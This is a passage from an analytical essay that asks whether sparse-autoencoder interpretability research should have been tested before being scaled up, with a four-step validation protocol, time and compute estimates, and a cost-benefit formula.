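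### Step 2: known concepts

The data for this step were available in May 2023. Gurnee and colleagues collected more than 100 yes-or-no tasks in ten categories, including the language of a document, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. They used these tasks to test neurons in seven Pythia models and published their data and code.

To test an SAE, researchers would train sparse probes on its latents for the same tasks and compare them with a linear probe on all the activations, a sparse probe on the neurons, and a classifier that uses word counts.

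One could also predict from Gurnee and colleagues' results where SAEs should help most. For each of 21 compound words, such as "social security", they found many neurons that could almost perfectly distinguish the phrase from others that share one of its words. On a wider range of text, however, these neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Adding up three of them separated "social security" from nearly everything else. An SAE that untangles superposition should have a single latent that detects the phrase as well as those three neurons combined.

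A few neurons already seemed to respond only to French or only to code in the Go language, so SAEs had less to improve there than on compound words. Finding that SAEs beat neurons mainly on compound words would support the theory behind them, while finding that they helped equally everywhere or nowhere would count against it.

The pass mark uses the design that Kantamneni and colleagues later adopted, which measures how much a toolkit of baselines gains from adding SAE probes. Suppose that gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.03. Over 100 tasks, the standard error of the average is

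$$\frac{0.03}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.003$$

so an average gain of 0.01 would be more than three standard errors above zero. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger because tasks in the same category share texts.

Some of the test data should come from a different source. For instance, the French examples are from the proceedings of the European Parliament, so researchers should also try the French probes on recipes or novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 how much a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset.

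If SAE probes passed, it would make sense to train SAEs on larger models and test them as detectors there. If the probes failed, people who want to detect a known concept should use a linear probe, and only editing or discovery could justify larger SAEs.

The most likely result of a test in 2023 was probably a mixed one, such as a gain only when there were few training examples. Researchers would then have needed to say in advance where they expected SAEs to win and repeat the test on new tasks. The early gains that Kantamneni and colleagues saw disappeared on closer inspection, so one round of testing wouldn't have been enough.

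### Step 3: interventions

Two good baselines for changing a model's behavior appeared in 2023. Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL by running it on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it processed a new prompt. This method requires no training and only two labelled examples.

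LEACE, the erasure method that Cunningham and colleagues compared with their latents for gender, needs more labels. It makes the average activation the same for texts with and without a concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. No linear classifier can then do better than one that ignores the activations. LEACE would therefore automatically win a comparison based on whether a linear probe can still find the concept, so researchers have to measure the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it predicts "he" or "she".

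Step 3 would extend the gender experiment to 20 concepts, half for steering and half for erasure. Researchers would have to choose the concepts before looking at the SAE's latents, and count a concept as a loss if the SAE has no suitable latent. Otherwise they might test only the concepts on which the SAE does well. They could use half the labelled examples to choose latents and the other half to measure the results.

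Researchers also need to account for side effects. Suppose an SAE edit removes 60% of a model's tendency to guess gender from names and raises its loss on ordinary text by 1%, while LEACE removes 80% but raises the loss by 3%. It isn't clear which is better, because a stronger SAE edit might also remove 80%. They should adjust the strength of each method until both raise the loss by the same amount, say 1%, and then compare how much of the tendency is left. They can weaken LEACE by applying only part of the change it makes.

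If the SAE and the best baseline were equally good, the SAE would win on at least 15 of 20 concepts only about 2% of the time. A pass would justify trying SAE edits on larger models and on behaviours that people want to change. After a failure, researchers should use the simpler methods for editing, though an SAE might still be useful for finding what to edit. If SAEs did well at erasure but badly at steering, the team should recommend them only for erasure and check whether it had chosen the wrong latents for steering.

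The protocol would have required a model large enough to write sensible text. Bricken and colleagues described their one-layer model as very weak, and nobody could have used it to test whether steering makes answers less fluent.

### Step 4: discovery

SAEs seemed most promising for finding things nobody had thought to look for, so the last step tests whether they can do that. Casper and colleagues had already planted hidden flaws in image classifiers and measured whether people could find them. A similar experiment with text was possible in 2023.

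One team would train several classifiers on top of a Pythia model, for example to separate positive from negative product reviews. In each training set, an irrelevant cue would nearly always accompany one answer. The cue would need to be hard to notice from reading a few reviews. Positive reviews might mention a day of the week slightly more often than negative ones, or tend to have an even number of sentences. The team would also need to check that each classifier relies on its cue, because otherwise there would be nothing to find.

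People who don't know the cues would then try to find them. An SAE would be available in 12 of the 24 searches, chosen at random. Everyone would have the same time and the same other tools, including neurons, linear probes and a way to search text. The pass mark is five extra successes because, with so few searches, only a large difference would be convincing. If 8 people succeeded with an SAE and 3 without, a gap at least that large in favour of SAEs would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

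A few classifiers should have no planted cue. The annotators in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for most random directions, so people searching thousands of latents may well find a convincing explanation based on a cue that isn't there. Counting these false alarms would show whether the SAE helps people find real cues or only gives them more material for plausible explanations.

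Researchers would also have to decide whether people may see the classifier's training data. In the later auditing game with a hidden goal, an agent could often solve the problem by searching the right documents, and the SAE did not reliably help. Ideally, researchers would run some searches with the data and some without, and report the results separately.

Passing this test would be the best reason to build larger SAEs, even if the small ones had failed at detection and editing. If the small SAEs failed this test, a laboratory should wait to build larger ones until a better small one passes. People might also notice odd latents without working out what connects them, which is roughly what happened to the agents in the auditing game. The laboratory should then work on better ways to search and summarise latents, because a larger dictionary would give people even more of them to read.

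### What was missing in 2023

In 2023, no SAEs for capable models were public; Google DeepMind did not release Gemma Scope until August 2024. A team outside the large laboratories would have had to train its own SAEs, probably on a model too small to do anything that worries safety researchers. The results might not have carried over to larger models, as the control with random weights later showed.

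There were also no public models with hidden goals for people to find. A classifier that relies on days of the week is a poor substitute for a chatbot with a hidden goal, so Step 4 could have shown that SAEs help people find a simple cue, but not that they help them detect deception.

Researchers hadn't agreed on any benchmarks either. SAEBench appeared in December 2024, but it would have been a mistake to wait for it, since Chanin now advises against using two of its measures. Chanin found that the measure with 113 probing datasets was the most reliable, and attributes this partly to the number of datasets. In that respect, the 100 or so tasks from May 2023 were better than the five datasets SAEBench began with.

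### How an SAE could fail or pass unfairly

SAEs were immature in 2023, so a bad test result might have reflected poor training. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made their latents sharper and easier to interpret, and they used 8 billion activations, compared with 5 to 50 million for Cunningham and colleagues. Someone who tested an SAE with too little training, or with mostly dead latents, could have rejected a method that would have worked a few months later. Choosing latents by what activates them could also have made steering look worse than it was, since researchers learned only later that other latents often steer better.

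To find out whether a failing SAE was worth improving, researchers could have tested three SAEs, each trained on ten times as much data as the one before. If the gap between SAE probes and linear probes shrank from 0.10 to 0.06 and then to 0.03, the SAE would have failed but would be worth improving. If the gap stayed at 0.10, more training of the same kind probably wouldn't help. Researchers could also have trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, as Smith and colleagues later did. This would help show whether the SAE had lost the information or people were choosing or combining its latents badly.

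An SAE can just as easily pass when it shouldn't. Beating neurons, for example, was a low bar. In a large dictionary, some latents may also fit the training labels by chance. Suppose an SAE has 73,728 latents, as the Gemma SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues did, and each is on or off at random for each example. With 16 training examples, a given latent matches all the labels, or is wrong on every one, with probability 2/2¹⁶. About two latents would therefore separate the training examples perfectly but be useless on new data.

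The choice of "no" examples can also mislead people. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95. But titles made up less than half of the text that activated it, and most of the rest was section headings. The "no" examples were a random sample of other text, so they included too few headings to lower the score much.

They give another example, a probe for politicians. If the "no" examples are the names of other people, the probe may detect anything political. If they are random words, it may detect any person. A fair test needs both kinds of "no" examples, including for linear probes.

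The baseline also needs as much effort as the SAE. Researchers who have spent months on SAEs know how to tune them well, but may spend only an afternoon on the linear probe. One remedy is to have someone else tune the baseline, ideally a person who expects SAEs to do worse, and to allow the same number of attempts for both methods before anyone looks at the test data.

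## How long testing first would have taken, and when it would have paid

A small team could probably have completed the whole protocol in 11 weeks to 18 months, or in about half that time with enough people to run the last three steps in parallel. That is little work compared with what the field put into SAEs in 2024, but a lot compared with what a few people had put in by the end of 2023. So testing first would probably have been worthwhile before the large expansion, but not before the early experiments.

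### What similar projects took

Papers rarely report how long the work took. The best-documented practical test is the two-week sprint on SAE probes by Kantamneni and Engels, who did most of the work themselves. They didn't have to train any SAEs because Google DeepMind had released some. They also had a head start on the data, which Kantamneni and colleagues say they originally collected for other purposes. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the longer study that reversed the result followed a few months after the first post.

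According to the MATS page on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, the sprint was part of the programme, whose cohorts last 12 weeks, with an optional extension of 6 to 12 months. Twelve weeks is therefore a reasonable guess for how long a small team's first serious project would take.

The computing time for one SAE depends a lot on how much data it learns from:

- Cunningham and colleagues needed less than an hour on one A40 graphics processor (GPU), for 5 to 50 million activations.
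- Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100, a faster GPU, for 500 million tokens.
- *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours on one A100, plus 10 minutes to evaluate the result.

### Estimates for the four steps

The figures above are sourced, but those in the next table are estimates, except the two weeks for Step 2 in the low case, which is the length of the sprint. All durations are in weeks.

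| Step | Low | Middle | High | Work involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Controls | 2 | 6 | 12 | Training 60 SAEs and judging 1,500 latents by hand |
| 2. Known concepts | 2 (sourced) | 12 | 26 | Probing with the SAEs from Step 1 on existing labelled data |
| 3. Interventions | 3 | 8 | 16 | Steering or erasing 20 concepts |
| 4. Discovery | 4 | 10 | 24 | Planting cues and running 24 searches |
| All four in turn | 11 | 36 | 78 | |
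| Steps 2 to 4 side by side | 6 | 18 | 38 | |
| Researcher-years | 0.4 | 2.1 | 6 | Two, three or four people taking the steps in turn |

For Step 1, suppose the team uses three layers in each of five Pythia models. Each layer needs four SAEs: the main one, one with a different random start, one on random weights and one with random directions. That makes 60 SAEs. At 12 GPU-hours each, they take 720 GPU-hours, or about a week on four GPUs. In each model, someone then judges 100 latents from the main SAEs, 100 from the random-weights SAEs and 100 from the random-directions SAEs, which makes 1,500 latents in total. At three minutes each, that takes 75 hours, or two weeks for one person.

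The controls may not need much data. Heap and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on 100 million tokens, and got similar results when they repeated some experiments with a billion. But a critic could fairly object that Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations. If training time grows in proportion to the data, training on that many would take eight days per SAE, and all 60 would take a month on 16 GPUs. People in 2023 were also still learning how to keep latents from dying, so the high case allows for training everything again.

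Most of the extra time in the middle case of Step 2 is spent on the baselines. Two weeks was enough to get an answer in 2024, but that answer no longer held with better baselines.

Nobody has documented a project quite like Step 3. If each concept took two working days, 20 concepts would take eight weeks. It would take less time if one script could handle every concept, and more if each behaviour had to be measured differently.

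The searches in Step 4 could be quick. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that in the original auditing game, one researcher in New York with access to an SAE finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. At a day each, 24 searches would take about five person-weeks. Planting the cues, checking that the classifiers rely on them and recruiting people who don't know them would probably take longer than the searches.

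### Compared with what happened

*Towards Monosemanticity* came out in October 2023, and the main negative results came out between January and March 2025, roughly 15 to 17 months later. A team that started the full protocol in October 2023 and took the steps in turn would have finished in December 2023 in the low case, June 2024 in the middle case and April 2025 in the high case, which is slightly after the negative results came out.

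If the last three steps run in parallel, the middle case ends in February 2024, three months before Anthropic published its SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and almost six months before Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope. Even the high case ends in June 2024, before Gemma Scope's release.

Most of the 15 to 17 months passed before anyone started one of these tests. The first of the four did not come out until October 2024, partly because outsiders had no good SAEs to test. Once Gemma Scope was public, all four sets of results came out within about eight months.

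But a single test might not have changed many minds. Smith and colleagues say their own results wouldn't have been enough to make them change course. A protocol with several steps would have given people more than one result, which is a reason not to stop after the quick version of Step 2.

### What went ahead in the meantime

In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out its goals of scaling and studying SAEs and summarised seven pieces of work, most of them about making or measuring SAEs. In one, the team tried Anthropic's new technique for reducing the number of dead latents, found that it did worse than the older method of resetting them, and modified it until it was competitive. In another, the team kept an SAE's directions but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents.

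Only one of the seven was close to a practical use. The team took steering directions that other researchers had made from pairs of prompts and tried to build better ones out of SAE latents. They succeeded in some cases and struggled in others. Step 3 would have turned this into a comparison on 20 concepts chosen in advance.

The update also says that the science of SAEs is hard to iterate on in language models, because experiments are slow and there is no ground truth. The team therefore looked for simpler models to study, but one kind was very difficult to build and the other was too simple for them to learn much about language models from it. Labelled data would have given them a different kind of ground truth. It shows whether a latent detects French, though not whether an SAE has found the model's real concepts.

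The largest public release of this period was Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma models and a few layers of a third (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024, *Gemma Scope*). The total is more than 2,000 if versions with different levels of sparsity are counted separately. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

Much of the difficulty was in handling the data. An activation in the 9-billion-parameter model is a list of 3,584 numbers, and the team stored each number in four bytes. Eight billion activations from a single place in the model therefore take up

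$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

or a little over 100 tebibytes. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. This was still cheaper than the alternative, because keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as generating them one more time.

Nanda's spoken estimate of about 20 petabytes is nearly right, since the actual figure of 20 pebibytes is 22.5 petabytes. His estimate of the compute, about as much as for training GPT-3, is probably much too high, since Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of that. This would make his estimate up to five times the real amount. Nanda said "all-in", which might include trial runs that the paper leaves out, but neither he nor Lieberum and colleagues say so.

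The announcement on the company's website, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives a different comparison, about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. The two official figures agree. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Gemma 2 9B learned from 8 trillion tokens and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, from 300 billion:

$$\frac{0.15 \times 6 \times (9 \times 10^9) \times (8 \times 10^{12})}{6 \times (175 \times 10^9) \times (300 \times 10^9)} \approx 0.21$$

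On A100s running at half their maximum speed, this would take an estimated 115,000 GPU-hours. The 60 SAEs for Step 1 would need 720 GPU-hours, or 0.6% of that. Even if each were trained on 8 billion activations, together they would need only a tenth of Gemma Scope's compute.

Researcher time is harder to compare. The announcement lists eight core contributors and two advisers, and the team says it spent much of 2024 on SAEs. If that means eight people for six to nine months, the work took four to six researcher-years (also an estimate). The full protocol in the middle case would have taken 2.1 researcher-years, between a third and a half as much. That is a lot to ask of one team as a check on its own work. Step 2 alone, with three people for 12 weeks, would have taken about 0.7 researcher-years.

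Gemma Scope also made later tests possible, so blocking it until SAEs had passed a test would have removed the best SAEs to test. But those tests didn't need 2,000 SAEs. Most of the comparisons by Kantamneni and colleagues used three, all from the same layer of one model. Google DeepMind could have released a few SAEs early, waited for results, and then decided whether to train the rest. Lieberum and colleagues wanted a complete set mainly so that people could trace how latents in different layers work together, which a few SAEs from one layer wouldn't allow. Their list of open problems included validating SAEs, measuring how good they are and applying them to real tasks.

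### Before, alongside or with a deadline

A team can schedule tests of a method in at least three ways. It can test before expanding, training large SAEs only after small ones have passed. It can have a few people run comparisons while everyone else continues the expansion. Or it can explore freely until a deadline and then look for a task that shows the work is making progress.

Only testing first delays the main work. Testing alongside it mostly takes staff time. In a team of eight, two people working on comparisons for 12 weeks would use about 6% of the team's year. The risk is that the team spends most of its budget before the results arrive, or has put so much work into the project by then that it explains away a bad result.

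Google DeepMind's two-week limit is one example of a deadline. The team advises people to set the period in advance and check in at the end, ideally with someone who isn't on the project. It also suggests stopping every few days to ask whether there is a big idea yet.

Two weeks would have been too short for SAEs. If the Conjecture researchers had applied this rule after their December 2022 post, their time would have run out in January 2023, even with an extension. That was about five months before SAEs showed promise on even the smallest language models. Google DeepMind does say that the right period depends on how slow and expensive the experiments are and how many people are involved. For SAEs, six months from October 2023 seems about right, because by April 2024 people had had time to fix the obvious problems in training, but the largest SAEs had not yet come out.

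Anthropic's new priorities include a different kind of limit, Lindsey's range of 6 to 18 months for research to start helping with safety. A team could explore for a year and still meet that limit, as long as the result was useful soon afterwards.

### When testing first pays

Whether to test first or expand straight away depends on a few quantities that can be combined in a formula. Let p be the chance that the method is a major advance, V its value if it is, and C the cost of the large programme. A test costs c. A good method passes it with probability s and a bad one with probability f. Even if a good method passes, the delay reduces its value by L. If the method fails, the programme doesn't go ahead.

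Without a test, a good method returns V − C and a bad one loses C, so the expected value is

$$p(V - C) - (1-p)C = pV - C$$

With a test, only the methods that pass cost or return anything beyond the price of the test:

$$ps(V - C - L) - (1-p)fC - c$$

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the gain from testing first:

$$\text{gain} = (1-p)(1-f)C - p(1-s)(V-C) - psL - c$$

The first term is the money saved by stopping bad methods. The second is the loss from wrongly stopping good ones, the third is the cost of delaying good ones that pass, and the fourth is the cost of the test.

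Here is an example in researcher-years, with invented inputs. Suppose the method has a 10% chance of being a major advance (p = 0.1), which would be worth 2,000 researcher-years of ordinary work (V = 2,000). Greenblatt gave similar odds for the whole ambitious project, with any method. A good method passes the test 70% of the time (s = 0.7) and a bad one 20% of the time (f = 0.2). The delay loses the equivalent of 50 researcher-years (L = 50), and the test takes 3 (c = 3), which is between the middle and high estimates for the protocol.

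| Cost of the programme | Value if nobody tests | Value with a test first | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 128.5 | −51.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 108.5 | +8.5 |
| 300 | −100 | 58.5 | +158.5 |

Testing first is a bad idea for the programme that costs 20, because it saves 14.4 by stopping bad methods but loses 59.4 by stopping 3 in 10 good ones. The programme that costs 300 is worthwhile only with testing first, since going ahead without a test is worse than doing nothing. The two policies are equally good when the programme costs about 89.

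The right row for the field in 2024 is hard to identify because nobody has counted the people working on SAEs. In the interview with Nanda, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of people to potentially hundreds. If 200 people spent half of 2024 on SAEs, they used 100 researcher-years, plus compute. The work before autumn 2023 probably took less than 20 researcher-years.

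For the programme that costs 100, the gain from testing first depends heavily on how many good methods pass the test. If 60% pass instead of 70%, the gain falls from 8.5 to −10. The test is worth running only if at least about 65% pass. For the programme that costs 20, 97% have to pass, and no test of SAEs in 2023 could have been relied on to do that. This is the best argument for letting the early work go ahead without testing first.

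It also means that a lenient test can be better than a strict one before a moderate expansion, though the strict test is better before a very large one. Suppose a two-week sprint, which may be too favourable to a method, passes 90% of good methods but also half of the bad ones. The sprint takes only 0.08 researcher-years. For the 100-researcher-year programme, the gain is about 21, more than twice as much as with the strict test. For the 300-researcher-year programme, the gain is about 113, less than the 158.5 from the strict test.

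Someone more optimistic about SAEs in 2023 would reach a different answer. If the chance of a major advance is 30% instead of 10%, testing first gains almost nothing, even for the programme that costs 300, because the risk of wrongly stopping a good method is much greater. So much of the disagreement about whether the field should have waited may be about how promising SAEs looked at the time.

The same inputs show when to test alongside the main work instead. This avoids the delay, which saves psL, or 3.5. But if the method fails, whatever people spent on it during the test is gone. In the example 75% of methods fail, so testing alongside is better as long as

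$$0.75 \times \text{spending during the test} < 3.5$$

or in other words as long as people spend less than about 4.7 researcher-years while they wait. Over an 18-week test, a team of eight would spend 2.8 and should carry on. A field of 100 people would spend about 35, so most of them should wait or work on something else.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a failed test ends the programme, but people can cut back and keep a small team on the method. Google DeepMind's team moved away from basic research on SAEs in March 2025, but the company released Gemma Scope 2, a collection that combines SAEs with transcoders, that December (Google DeepMind, 2025).

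Testing first is more attractive if a failed test leads to only a partial cutback. Suppose that after a failure, a few people spend 5 researcher-years improving the method and 3 more testing it again, with the same chances of passing as before, and that a good method that passes only the second time loses twice as much from the delay. For the 100-researcher-year programme, the gain from testing first rises from 8.5 to about 26, because a good method now has a 91% chance of passing one of the two tests. For the 20-researcher-year programme, testing first still loses about 21, less than half the original loss. Only the largest programme does slightly worse, because a second test also lets more bad methods pass.

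The formula also assumes that a test leaves the method unchanged, but people often learn from a test what to fix, as Smith and colleagues did when they retrained their SAEs on real conversations. They also point out that the experiment on removing dangerous knowledge became one of the measures in SAEBench. In the example with a programme that takes 100 researcher-years, a test that raised the chance of a major advance from 10% to 11% would add about 13 researcher-years of value, more than four times the researcher time the test takes.

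Finally, the value of success, V, may depend on the size of the programme. A programme of 300 researcher-years might achieve something that one of 100 never could, such as SAEs good enough to monitor the newest models. If so, the rows of the table can't be compared as if they shared the same V. For the largest programme, though, testing first remains the better choice unless V exceeds about 7,300, more than three and a half times the original figure, with the other inputs unchanged. The dependence of V on size matters more if expansion is the only way to find out whether the method works, as it was for models as capable as Claude 3 Sonnet.
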